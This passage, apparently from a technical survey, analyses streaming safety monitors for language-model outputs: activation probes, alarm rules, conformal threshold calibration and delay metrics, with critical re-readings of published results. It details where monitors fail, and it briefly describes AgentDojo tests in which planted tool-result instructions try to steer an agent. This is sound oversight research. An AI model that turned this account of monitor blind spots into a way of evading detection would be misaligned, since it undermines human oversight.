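Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (1.2, 1.6) could be a mixture of the first two features, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or the third feature alone, with a strength of 2. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder uses the third. Researchers hope that such a feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as threats or stolen passwords. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

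*NExT-Guard* selects features by comparing safe and unsafe examples. For each example, it records the highest value that every feature reaches at any token. It then gives each feature a weight:

weight = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) ÷ (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe)

A feature that averages 3.0 on unsafe examples and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, gets a weight of 1.67. Another feature has a larger difference, averaging 6 and 2, but its standard deviations are 6 and 4, so its weight is only 0.4. The method keeps the features with the highest weights, typically 32 of them. During generation, it multiplies each feature's value at the current token by its weight and adds up the results. If these two features have values of 2 and 1, they add 3.73 to the total. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

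This is still a linear probe, but it takes autoencoder features as input and uses a formula instead of the usual training. Features from layer 18 scored about 20 F1 points higher than features from layer 9, and layer 27 did about as well as layer 18.

On three sets of prompts, the monitor has an average F1 of 90.8, compared with 84.4 for its parent guard, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. This is weak evidence about streaming, because a prompt is complete before the model begins to answer. Most of the lead comes from one dataset, Aegis, where the monitor scores 88.9 and the parent guard 75.0. The monitor also leads on responses (84.3 against 77.7), but that lead comes from SafeRLHF alone.

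### How far "training-free" goes

*NExT-Guard* describes its method as "training-free". According to the introduction, the method uses public autoencoders trained on the guard's base model. But the description of the experiments says that the team trained an autoencoder on the guard itself, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. If that autoencoder produced the main results, reproducing them with a different guard might require training another one.

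The method also needs safety labels to choose the 32 features and set their weights, which is a simple form of supervised training. It does not need token-level labels or further training of the guard. A variant that trains a classifier on up to 10,000 features had slightly lower averages, 90.4 for prompts and 82.0 for responses, so using the simple formula does not seem to hurt performance.

The paper doesn't name the safety datasets the labelled examples came from. If they included Aegis as well as SafeRLHF, the monitor may have adapted to the labels of the two datasets where its lead is largest. A test with examples from unrelated datasets would show how much of the lead remains.

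In the main experiments, the activations come from the guard model, which reads text that other models wrote, so this version needs only black-box access to the protected model. The results support the idea that activations are a good basis for a monitor, but they don't show any benefit from reading the activations of the model that writes the response.

### Scoring during the model's own computation

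*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations. Some of the group also built Kelp. The probe runs within the forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. It scores the text up to the current token, and the software returns this score along with the output. PGuard does not change the model's weights or generated text.

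PGuard reads hidden states from three layers and gives each layer a weight that can change from token to token. A learned formula rates the layers, and ratings of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probe then takes the weighted average of the three hidden states. One version scores this average directly, with no memory of its own. Another adds a GRU, much like Kelp's. A third keeps several moving averages of earlier hidden states, which discount older states at different rates. *TrajGuard* uses a sliding window over recent hidden states for a similar purpose.

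Lin and colleagues compared these versions with several monitors that start from the same model, Qwen3-8B. The middle column gives the average F1 on eight sets of responses, and the last column leaves out S-Eval:

| Monitor | All eight sets | Without S-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard, no memory | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| PGuard, GRU | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| PGuard, moving averages | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| *NExT-Guard* | 0.634 | 0.646 |
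| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.866 | 0.877 |

PGuard's best version has a higher average than Qwen3Guard-Stream over the eight sets, but it leads on only three of them, and its average is no longer higher when S-Eval is excluded. PGuard and S-Eval share at least four authors, so PGuard's training labels may follow a policy similar to S-Eval's. About two-thirds of PGuard's text training data came from the company's own annotations. The team also tuned a separate threshold for each of 29 harm categories, while most competitors ran with default settings.

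Memory added 3 to 4 points in PGuard's tests, where the version without memory already did well. In Kelp's tests, memory raised F1 at the last token from 0.24 to 0.84, but much of this gain probably comes from a weak starting point. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, PGuard's version without memory was the best of the three on prompts about cyberattacks and weapons.

*NExT-Guard*'s low average comes mainly from datasets that its own paper didn't use. On the three that the paper did use, the average is 0.78, but on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, the method's F1 is 0.18 and it flagged 58% of the safe responses. These results may understate what the method can do, because a competitor ran it on an ordinary language model instead of a guard model and used the competitor's own calibration. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that the 32 features work equally well on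 every dataset.

The main accuracy tests used existing responses, so the protected model only processed text that other models had written. A smaller experiment used responses that a protected model, Qwen3.5-Flash, wrote to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The published percentages are consistent with the detector catching 19 of 22 unsafe responses and raising one false alarm. This result is encouraging, but 22 unsafe responses are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

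The evidence on overhead is stronger. PGuard reduced the number of tokens generated per second by less than 3% in all the team's tests, which included a model with 122 billion parameters. Running a second large guard raised the cost of the service to as much as 2.7 times the original. The version of PGuard with moving averages slowed generation by about 5% before the team optimized it, for example by letting it update its memory at every token but compute a score only at every tenth. These figures exclude the operator's work of choosing layers and training a new probe for each model.

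### When access to the activations adds accuracy

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has received, so anyone with a copy of the model can recompute them from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. A probe on an open-weight model therefore uses no information that an outsider couldn't obtain this way. However, the probe requires almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

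This suggests that a probe and a separate guard should be about equally good at detecting harmful content if they start from similar models and learn from similar data. The Kelp team came close to testing this when they trained Kelp on FineHarm with Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model and compared it with the largest SCM, a separate guard that starts from the same model and learned from the same responses. During streaming, Kelp had a macro F1 of 97.6 and SCM had 97.5. Kelp caught slightly more harmful responses (99.1% against 97.2%) but also raised more false alarms (3.6% against 2.3%). Kelp did not use the token-level labels that SCM needs.

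For harmful content, the main benefit of a probe therefore seems to be its low cost. A probe can still improve accuracy for an operator who can't afford to run a large guard on every response. If that operator would realistically use a small text classifier such as RoBERTa instead, Kelp's 7-point lead is a fair reason to use the activations.

Factual errors are different because whether an answer is a guess depends on what the particular model has learned. A separate guard may have learned the right answer, but it can't infer the protected model's confidence from the text. The protected model's own signals could add useful information, though in Roy and colleagues' tests, token probabilities provided more of it than activations did.

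A cleaner test of harmful-content detection would use responses from the protected model and train a probe and a separate copy of that model on the same labels. Each monitor would also need its own alarm rule, tuned on separate data, because a single threshold for both could make one of them flag everything.

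## Turning a running score into an alarm

A classifier that is right about nearly every prefix can still be a poor monitor, because one error anywhere in a safe response counts as a false alarm for the whole response.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of safe prefixes, and its errors at different checks are independent. The share of safe responses with at least one false alarm in n checks is then:

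1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This gives the earlier figure of 39% for 500 checks, but only 2% for 20 checks, which might be one per sentence of a long answer. To keep the rate at 1% over 500 checks, the classifier could wrongly flag only 0.002% of safe prefixes.

Real token scores are correlated, and an answer on a sensitive subject may score high for a hundred tokens in a row. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If each response is checked n times, the false alarm rate for whole responses is at least the rate per check and at most n times that rate. With 500 checks and a rate of 0.1% per check, it could range from 0.1%, if the same few responses cause a false alarm at every check, to 50%, if no response causes more than one.

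To narrow this range, the evaluator has to run the monitor over complete safe responses and count how many set off an alarm at any point. Adding more labelled prefixes would not narrow it.

### First crossings, averages and repeated crossings

The simplest alarm rule fires the first time a score reaches the threshold. Other rules are meant to ignore brief spikes, by averaging the last few scores (smoothing) or by waiting for several high ones. The table shows how four rules, all with a threshold of 0.7, perform on three invented runs of six scores each.

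| Rule | Spike: 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | Rise: 0.05, 0.05, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.80 | Scatter: 0.05, 0.92, 0.10, 0.91, 0.10, 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 2 |
| Average of the last three | No alarm | Check 5 | No alarm |
| Two crossings in a row | No alarm | Check 4 | No alarm |
| Three crossings in total | No alarm | Check 5 | Check 6 |

If the spike comes from a harmless response, only the first-crossing rule raises a false alarm. However, the other rules react to the rise one or two checks later. That delay hardly matters for a monitor that checks every token, but one that checks once per sentence could let two more harmful sentences through. It would also miss harm that appears only in the last sentence, because there is no second check to confirm it. SCM, the guard trained on FineHarm, might produce scores similar to the scattered run,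 since its training labels mark only some of the words in a harmful sentence.

Counting total crossings works badly for long responses. If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of error, a rule that needs four crossings would flag about 0.2% of safe responses with 500 tokens, but 73% of those with 5,000. A rule that needs two crossings in a row would flag 0.05% of the shorter responses and 0.5% of the longer ones, but these figures are too low for real scores, where errors come in runs. If half of all spikes last for two tokens or more, waiting for a second high score removes only about half of the false alarms.

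Comparing the rules at one threshold is also unfair, because a rule that ignores spikes can use a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms. Whether a rule flags a response depends on one number. For a first crossing it is the highest score, for smoothing the highest average, for two in a row the highest level that two neighbouring scores both reach, and for three in total the third-highest score. An evaluator can use these numbers to set each rule's threshold so that all the rules flag the same share of safe responses, and then compare how many unsafe responses they catch and how soon.

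### Choosing a threshold from safe responses

Schirmer and colleagues use the first-crossing rule and choose its threshold by calibration, testing thresholds on labelled responses set aside for this purpose. To control false alarms, the operator runs the monitor over n safe responses and records the highest danger score for each. For any threshold λ, R̂(λ) is the share of these responses that the monitor would flag.

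The obvious choice for a 5% target would be a threshold that flags 5% of the calibration responses. That is slightly too lenient, because the threshold fits the calibration set better than it will fit new responses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add a correction. For false alarms, their method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

n ÷ (n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

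where ε is the target. If the monitor flags k of the n responses, the left-hand side is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1). With 199 safe responses and a target of 5%, (k + 1) ÷ 200 must be at most 0.05, so the monitor may flag at most 9 of them.

The threshold goes just above the tenth-highest of the 199 recorded scores. A new safe response brings the total to 200 scores, and the monitor flags it only if its score is among the top ten. If the new response is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. This is true however accurate the monitor is, so even a useless monitor would meet the target, but it would catch very few unsafe responses.

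The method works only if raising the threshold never increases the loss, which is the quantity the operator wants to limit. False alarms meet this condition, because a higher threshold can only remove them. A loss that penalised badly timed alarms on unsafe responses would violate it, because raising the threshold could shift the alarm on a response from too early to on time, and then to too late. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

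### From an average to a particular threshold

The 5% in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The operator has only one, and its threshold may give a higher false alarm rate. If the set contains 199 safe responses and the threshold flags 9 of them, the true false alarm rate would be above 5% for a little under half of possible calibration sets, and nearly 8% or higher for about one in twenty.

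Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method, which calculates an upper confidence bound on the true false alarm rate and accepts a threshold only if this bound is within the target. With a 5% target and 95% confidence, at most one calibration set in twenty leads to a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 5%.

For a count of false alarms, the operator can get this bound from the binomial distribution. If the true rate were 5%, the monitor would flag four or fewer of 199 safe responses only 2.7% of the time, but five or fewer 6.4% of the time. The operator may therefore accept a threshold that flags four responses, but not one that flags five. Schirmer and colleagues use a more cautious formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which would allow three. The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which catches fewer unsafe responses.

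### How much data a low target needs

A false alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for many services, but lower targets need many more calibration responses. The table gives the minimum number of safe responses, assuming the monitor flags none of them.

| Target | Control on average | Control with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The middle column comes from setting k = 0 in the formula, which requires 1 ÷ (n + 1) to be no higher than the target. The last column uses the exact binomial bound. If the true false alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n responses would be 0.999^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. With fewer responses, even a test with no false alarms can't rule out a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

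At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to be above the highest score of any response in the set, so one odd response can push it so high that the monitor catches almost nothing. With a larger set, a few responses can score above the threshold. For example, with 9,999 safe responses and a target of 0.1%, the method that controls the false-alarm rate on average allows nine false alarms in the set.

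Label errors are a serious problem at this level. If 0.5% of the 2,995 "safe" responses are really unsafe, the threshold has to be above the scores of about 15 responses that the monitor ought to catch. The automatic judges used for most current datasets make errors more often than this, so an operator with a target of 0.1% would probably need people to check the highest-scoring calibration responses. These reviewers would have to apply the same policy to every response, because just deleting the highest scorers would make the threshold too low.

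### A test that accumulates evidence

The first-crossing rule uses only the highest score and ignores the rest. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the whole sequence instead. At each step, their method compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed attempt with how likely they would be in a successful one:

M_t = p(s₁, …, s_t | failure) ÷ p(s₁, …, s_t | success)

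For example, suppose a monitor gives high danger scores to 30% of the steps in wrong solutions to math problems and 10% of the steps in correct ones, independently at each step. The ratio starts at 1. Each high score multiplies it by 3 (0.3 ÷ 0.1), and each low score multiplies it by about 0.78 (0.7 ÷ 0.9). Three high scores bring it to 27, while one high score followed by five low ones leaves it at about 0.85. Later low scores can therefore offset an early high one, which never happens with a rule based on the highest score.

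For a correct solution, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1, so the ratio does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, such a ratio has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however many steps the solution has.

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a small classifier for each step on part of the calibration data. Because errors in these estimates can break the guarantee, their second version replaces the fixed limit of 20 with a threshold computed from the remaining calibration data. To set it, they record the highest ratio that each successful attempt reaches and then apply a binomial bound, much as Schirmer and colleagues do with raw scores.

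Sadhuka and colleagues tested the second version on six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions, and found it better than a plain threshold with the same kind of guarantee. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, both methods had a target false alarm rate of 40%. The sequential test caught 78% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 31%, while the plain threshold caught 36% with a false alarm rate of 12%.

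These figures don't show how the methods would compare at equal false alarm rates, because the plain threshold produced less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. Coarse scores may be the cause. For the agents that used tools, the scores came from Claude Haiku 3.5, which wrote each probability as text. If many successful attempts have a lowest score of exactly 0.6, a threshold flags either all of them or none. The sequential test combines several scores, so there are more distinct values at which to set its threshold.

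Sadhuka and colleagues also tested the scores without calibration. On HotpotQA, stopping an attempt whenever its estimated chance of success fell below 40% flagged 60% of the successful attempts, a false alarm rate of 60%. Setting the threshold at 40% therefore does not limit the false alarm rate to 40%.

### Plain thresholds against the sequential test

Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches again and got a different result. They gave the same scores and calibration data to four monitors: a threshold with control on average, a threshold with control at high confidence, and the two versions of e-valuator. They tested the monitors on solutions to MATH problems, on FineHarm, and on conversations Anthropic had collected in which people hired or recruited for the task tried to make a model misbehave.

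| | MATH | FineHarm | Anthropic's red-teaming conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Process reward model, at each step | SCM, at each token | Llama Guard, at each turn |
| False alarms | Within target, except for e-valuator with the fixed limit | Within target | Within target |
| Detection rate | E-valuator with a calibrated limit about equal to the high-confidence threshold | Close to 100%, highest for the plain thresholds | Below 80%, highest for e-valuator with a calibrated limit |
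| Earliest alarms | Plain thresholds | Plain thresholds | Plain thresholds |

The exception on MATH was Mistral-7B's solutions, where the fixed-limit version exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues had warned of this weakness, since the guarantee assumes an exact ratio and the method only estimates it. The fixed-limit version also caught the most wrong solutions at low targets, partly because it raised too many false alarms.

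Both plain thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, well before e-valuator. The delay figures include only the responses each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late can look slower. This could account for some of the gap on the red-teaming conversations, where the calibrated e-valuator caught more, but not for the gap on FineHarm, where the plain thresholds were both earlier and slightly better at detection.

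The number of checks is a likely reason for e-valuator's weaker result on FineHarm. The method trains a classifier for each step, and a response can have hundreds of tokens. The later the step, the fewer calibration responses are long enough to provide data for it. A single threshold doesn't need data for each step, but it has to suit all of them. If safe responses often get high scores in their first ten tokens, when their meaning is still unclear, the threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms there and may then miss unsafe output later. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest separate thresholds for different steps.

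The results probably conflict because the two teams used different models to produce the scores. Each team's method did well in that team's own tests. A calibrated threshold is the sensible starting point for an operator with a good token-level guard, because it is simpler than the sequential test and did at least as well on FineHarm. The sequential test seems more promising where each response has only a few noisy scores, as in the red-teaming conversations.

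The targets on MATH ran from 5 to 50%, so the results provide no evidence about targets such as 0.1%, where the calibration set has to be much larger and the threshold depends on a few extreme scores. The difference between the monitors might also change at such low targets, since a monitor that separates typical safe and unsafe responses well can still fail to distinguish the most suspicious-looking safe responses from unsafe ones.

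### What a high AUC leaves open

AUC covers all thresholds, but an operator uses only one, usually one with few false alarms. Suppose 8% of safe responses score higher than every unsafe response, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe response. The AUC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags fewer than 8% of the safe responses catches no unsafe ones.

Gao found a similar result with agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In AgentDojo, a public benchmark, an agent receives a tool result that contains an attacker's instructions. A probe reads the agent's activations just before its next action and predicts whether the agent will do what the attacker wants. Gao ran each case ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case.

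One probe had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but with a threshold calibrated for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. An operator who saw only the AUC would not have expected this failure. Part of the gap may come from the grouping, because the AUC was calculated over attempts and the detection rate over cases.

Gao's main probe, which read the activations at the last token, raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), against a target of 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result this high would have been about 0.2%. The calibration was mathematically sound, but the test cases evidently differed from the calibration cases.

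A further test used ST-WebAgentBench, where agents carry out tasks in a web browser. The probe had an AUC of 0.87, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent groups of safe attempts. Limiting the false alarm rate to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 groups, and limiting it to 5% requires 59, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so reporting its false alarm rate as 0% in a results table would make it look perfect.

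A calibration set can contain many scores and still be too small. If an agent takes a dozen actions in one task, the monitor scores each of them, but these scores are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, a calibration set of 100 responses with 500 tokens each has 50,000 token scores, but only 100 samples for estimating the false alarm rate of whole responses. If the 100 responses come from ten prompts with ten answers each, the effective sample may be even smaller.

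Choosing the monitor with the highest AUC can also be a mistake. Gao trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request, aiming for good performance at low false alarm rates. This lowered the probe's AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false alarm target, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt for a 5% target lowered the detection rate from 72% to 57%. The example shows that AUC and detection rate can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish a better way to train probes.

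A high AUC is evidence that a probe's scores contain information about the outcome. In two of Gao's four settings, adding activations to a text-based monitor also raised the detection rate at low false alarm rates. The AgentDojo result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters and one type of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often probes fail, though it is still a good reason to report the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate.

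### Limiting what gets through

Controlling false alarms requires only safe examples. An operator may instead want to limit the share of unsafe responses that the monitor misses. Schirmer and colleagues do this by applying the same calibration to unsafe responses and choosing the highest threshold that still catches enough of them. The method met its targets on MATH, but low targets for missed errors led to high false alarm rates. One threshold can't guarantee low rates of both missed errors and false alarms unless the scores separate safe and unsafe responses well.

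The calibration set must also contain the kinds of unsafe responses that will occur later, which is difficult if attackers invent new methods. Hu, Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this problem for prompts in *OSCS* (2026). Their system needs no malicious examples and decides whether to accept each prompt as it arrives. It compares the scores of known harmless prompts with those of all incoming prompts, most of which have no labels.

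*SAFER* (2026), a related method from the same team, gives the calculation for a batch of inputs:

P(harmless | score) = share of harmless inputs × density among harmless inputs ÷ density among all inputs

Suppose 90% of inputs are harmless, and a certain score is half as common among harmless inputs as among all inputs. An input with this score has a 45% chance of being harmless. SAFER accepts inputs starting with those most likely to be harmless, and stops before their average risk, meaning the chance of malice, exceeds the target. With a target of 5%, it could accept three inputs with risks of 1%, 2% and 6%, which average 3%. A fourth with a risk of 14% would raise the average to 5.75%, so SAFER would reject it.

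This limits the "false acceptance rate", which SAFER's formula defines as the share of accepted inputs that are malicious. SAFER's introduction instead defines it as the share of malicious inputs that the system accepts. If 1% of inputs are malicious, a system that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 1% by the formula, so it meets a 5% target without catching anything. A service with few attacks would need a much lower target.

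According to *OSCS*, the guarantee holds under mild conditions, apart from an excess that shrinks towards zero. SAFER's version assumes that malicious inputs never score like the most ordinary harmless ones, an assumption an attacker would try to break. The public code for *OSCS* runs tests on text classifiers that were trained to give the wrong answer when the input contains a hidden trigger. This differs greatly from monitoring a response during generation, where the monitor would have to make a new decision at every prefix and the method would need to account for these repeated decisions.

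### When calibration data differ from live traffic

The calculation with 200 ranks assumes that the calibration responses and the new response are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. The new response is then equally likely to hold any rank. If new safe responses tend to score higher than the calibration ones, the new response is more likely to be in the top ten, and the 5% limit no longer holds. Suppose an operator calibrates a monitor on customer-service chats and then uses it on a forum for nurses, where 30% of safe answers score above the threshold because they discuss overdoses and wounds. The false alarm rate is then 30%, and correcting for sample size would not have prevented this.

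The assumption can fail before the monitor is deployed. A threshold calibrated on FineHarm would probably be too low for ordinary traffic, because the dataset's filter removed many of the safe responses most likely to score high. Calibrating on the monitor's own training data has a similar effect, because the monitor has learned to give those safe responses low scores. An operator who tries ten alarm rules on one calibration set and keeps the best also loses the guarantee, unless they set the final threshold on a fresh set of responses.

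Exchangeability is enough for control on average. Gao points out that the high-confidence version also requires the responses to be independent draws from the same distribution. Ten answers to one prompt could be exchangeable without being independent, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average false alarm rate across all safe traffic, and the rate can be much higher for some users. If the monitor flags 1% of responses in nine-tenths of the safe traffic and 41% in the remaining tenth, the overall rate is 5%. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. To protect a particular group, an operator has to calibrate on that group separately, using as many safe responses from it as the overall calibration would need.

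## Measuring detection, delay, false alarms and cost

Calibration sets a limit on how often a monitor interrupts safe responses. An evaluator still has to measure how many unsafe responses the monitor catches, how soon it catches them and what it costs to run. Published tests use different metrics for these, and a better monitor can look worse on some of them.

### Six figures for the same three responses

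This example uses three invented responses. A shoplifting guide has 10 sentences and gives its first usable advice in sentence 4. A story of 20 sentences turns into instructions for a phone scam at sentence 12. A guide to sharpening kitchen knives has 8 sentences and is safe throughout.

Monitor A flags the shoplifting guide at sentence 2 and the knife guide at sentence 3, but never flags the story. Given the complete responses, it classifies only the shoplifting guide as unsafe. Monitor B gives the same results, except that it also flags the story at sentence 16 and classifies the complete story as unsafe.

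| Figure | What it measures | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level F1 | F1 of the verdicts on complete responses | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Streaming F1 | F1 if any alarm flags the response | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Detection within two sentences | Share of unsafe responses flagged by sentence 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean first detection sentence | Average sentence of the first alarm, over unsafe responses that the monitor flags | 2 | 9 |
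| Fractional delay | Average of alarm position ÷ response length, over the same responses | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Streaming false alarm rate | Share of safe responses flagged at any point | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues at Alibaba report both versions of F1 for their probe, Kelp. Yu and colleagues report sentence-based detection and the streaming false alarm rate for SentGuard. Schirmer and colleagues use fractional delay.

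Monitor B is clearly better, because it catches everything that monitor A catches, at the same points, and also catches the story. Yet its mean first detection sentence is 9, compared with 2 for monitor A, and its mean fractional delay is 0.50, compared with 0.20. Both averages leave out responses that a monitor never flags, so they include monitor B's late detection of the story but not monitor A's failure to detect it.

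Detection within two sentences doesn't have this problem, since a miss counts as a failure. But monitor B gets no credit for the story under this measure. To get credit, it would have to flag the story at least ten sentences before anything unsafe appeared.

One solution is to give every miss the longest possible delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which deals with false statements, counts the tokens from the start of the error to the alarm. If the monitor misses the error or fires before it, the delay runs from the start of the error to the end of the response. If we apply this rule but count sentences instead of tokens, monitor A has delays of 6 and 8, an average of 7. Monitor B has delays of 6 and 4, an average of 5, so B now ranks ahead.

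The same paper sets all detectors to an equal false alarm rate before it compares their delays. In one comparison, that rate is one false alarm per 100 tokens of correct text, or about five in a correct answer of 500 tokens. The resulting delays are therefore little help in predicting the delay of a monitor that must raise no alarm on most safe responses.

### Two misleading averages in SentGuard's tests

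The problem with missed responses also appears in real results. Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with several guards and with two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, prompted to judge the text. On WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen caught more unsafe responses than GPT-5.5 at every reported cutoff, from 64% against 23% within one sentence to 80% against 73% within six. But GPT-5.5 had a slightly better mean first detection sentence, 8.22 against 8.25, and Yu and colleagues call its score the strongest baseline.

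Qwen3Guard may have caught some difficult responses that GPT-5.5 missed, but only very late. It may also have been slower on responses that both caught. The published cutoffs stop at six sentences, which isn't enough to tell whether either happened.

Some unsafe responses also seem to be missing from GPT-5.5's results. The open guards' percentages on WildGuardTest are consistent with a total of 284 unsafe responses, but GPT-5.5's are consistent with only 274. The service may have refused to process the other ten. Counting them as misses would lower GPT-5.5's detection within one sentence only from 23.4% to 22.5%, but a larger number of missing responses could change a ranking.

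Fractional delay has another weakness, which is that it depends on the length of the response. SentGuard read 26.7% of an unsafe response before its alarm on BeaverTails and only 4.7% on WildGuardTest, so it might seem to react almost six times as fast on WildGuardTest. Yu and colleagues also report how many tokens each early stop saved, which makes it possible to estimate the alarm's actual position:

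| Test set | Share read before the alarm | Tokens saved | Approximate length | Approximate alarm position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 87 tokens | Token 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 111 tokens | Token 21 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 273 tokens | Token 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 473 tokens | Token 22 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 180 tokens | Token 16 |

The last two columns are estimates because they treat each percentage as a share of the average length. Still, the alarm seems to come after about 20 tokens on all five test sets, and the percentages differ mainly because some responses are much longer than others.

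### SentGuard's lead at unequal false alarm rates

The next table compares SentGuard's averages over its five test sets with those of the other guards. SentGuard's training data came from StreamSafe, one of the five, so the table also gives averages without StreamSafe, calculated from the published results.

| Guard | Detected within two sentences | False alarm rate | Detected, without StreamSafe | False alarm rate, without StreamSafe |
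|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% | 84.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 73.7% | 22.9% | 73.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% | 75.2% | 20.5% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.1% | 11.5% | 65.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% | 62.2% | 8.8% |

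Without StreamSafe, SentGuard's lead over WildGuard shrinks from about 10 points to 6. StreamSafe includes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and several guards did badly on it. LlamaGuard3, for instance, flagged 59% of StreamSafe's safe responses. SentGuard was trained on similar examples, so the part of its lead that comes from StreamSafe is weak evidence that it is better at detecting unsafe output in general.

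The differences in false alarm rate don't explain SentGuard's lead. A guard usually catches more by flagging more, which also raises false alarms, but SentGuard has the highest detection rate of the eight guards and the lowest false alarm rate, or nearly the lowest without StreamSafe. On Safe-RLHF, three guards happen to have almost equal false alarm rates of 15.2 to 15.3%. Of these, SentGuard caught 98% of unsafe responses within two sentences, Qwen3Guard-Stream 92% and LlamaGuard3 85%.

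Qwen3Guard's two versions are hard to compare because their false alarm rates differ. On WildGuardTest, the version for complete responses, which Yu and colleagues reran after every sentence, caught 64.1% of unsafe responses in the first sentence, with a false alarm rate of 7.9%. The streaming version caught 33.8%, with a false alarm rate of 4.0%.

If an operator ignored the first version's alarms on a random half of all responses, its false alarm rate would fall to 4.0% and it would catch about 32% of unsafe responses in the first sentence, slightly fewer than the streaming version. A stricter threshold should do better than random choice, so at equal false alarm rates the first version would probably catch between 32% and 64%. The published figures therefore don't show whether it has a large advantage over the streaming version or none.

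Yu and colleagues could have matched the rates. Their formal description of SentGuard includes a threshold on the probability of "unsafe", but their experiments used the guard's written verdict and counted "uncertain" as an alarm. An evaluator can usually turn a written verdict into a graded signal by reading the probability that the guard assigns to the word "unsafe". This requires access to the guard's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

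### One unsafe response in a thousand

About 43% of the responses in StreamSafe's test set are unsafe, probably far more than in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 responses were unsafe, SentGuard at its average rates would catch about 91 of them within two sentences and flag about 7,400 safe responses. About 1.2% of its alarms would be correct, and catching all 100 unsafe responses would raise this to only 1.3%.

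For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly one eightieth of SentGuard's average. Ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer false alarms than these benchmarks, which contain many safe responses to alarming prompts, but the benchmark results can't show how many fewer.

Whether 7,400 false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If each alarm ends the response, 7,400 people lose a harmless answer. If each alarm instead sends the text to a slower classifier that keeps 95% of the correct alarms and rejects 98% of the false ones, about 86 correct and 148 false alarms remain, so 37% of the remaining alarms are correct. A monitor can therefore be useful for selecting text to check further even if it raises too many false alarms to make the final decision.

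### Whether an earlier alarm is better

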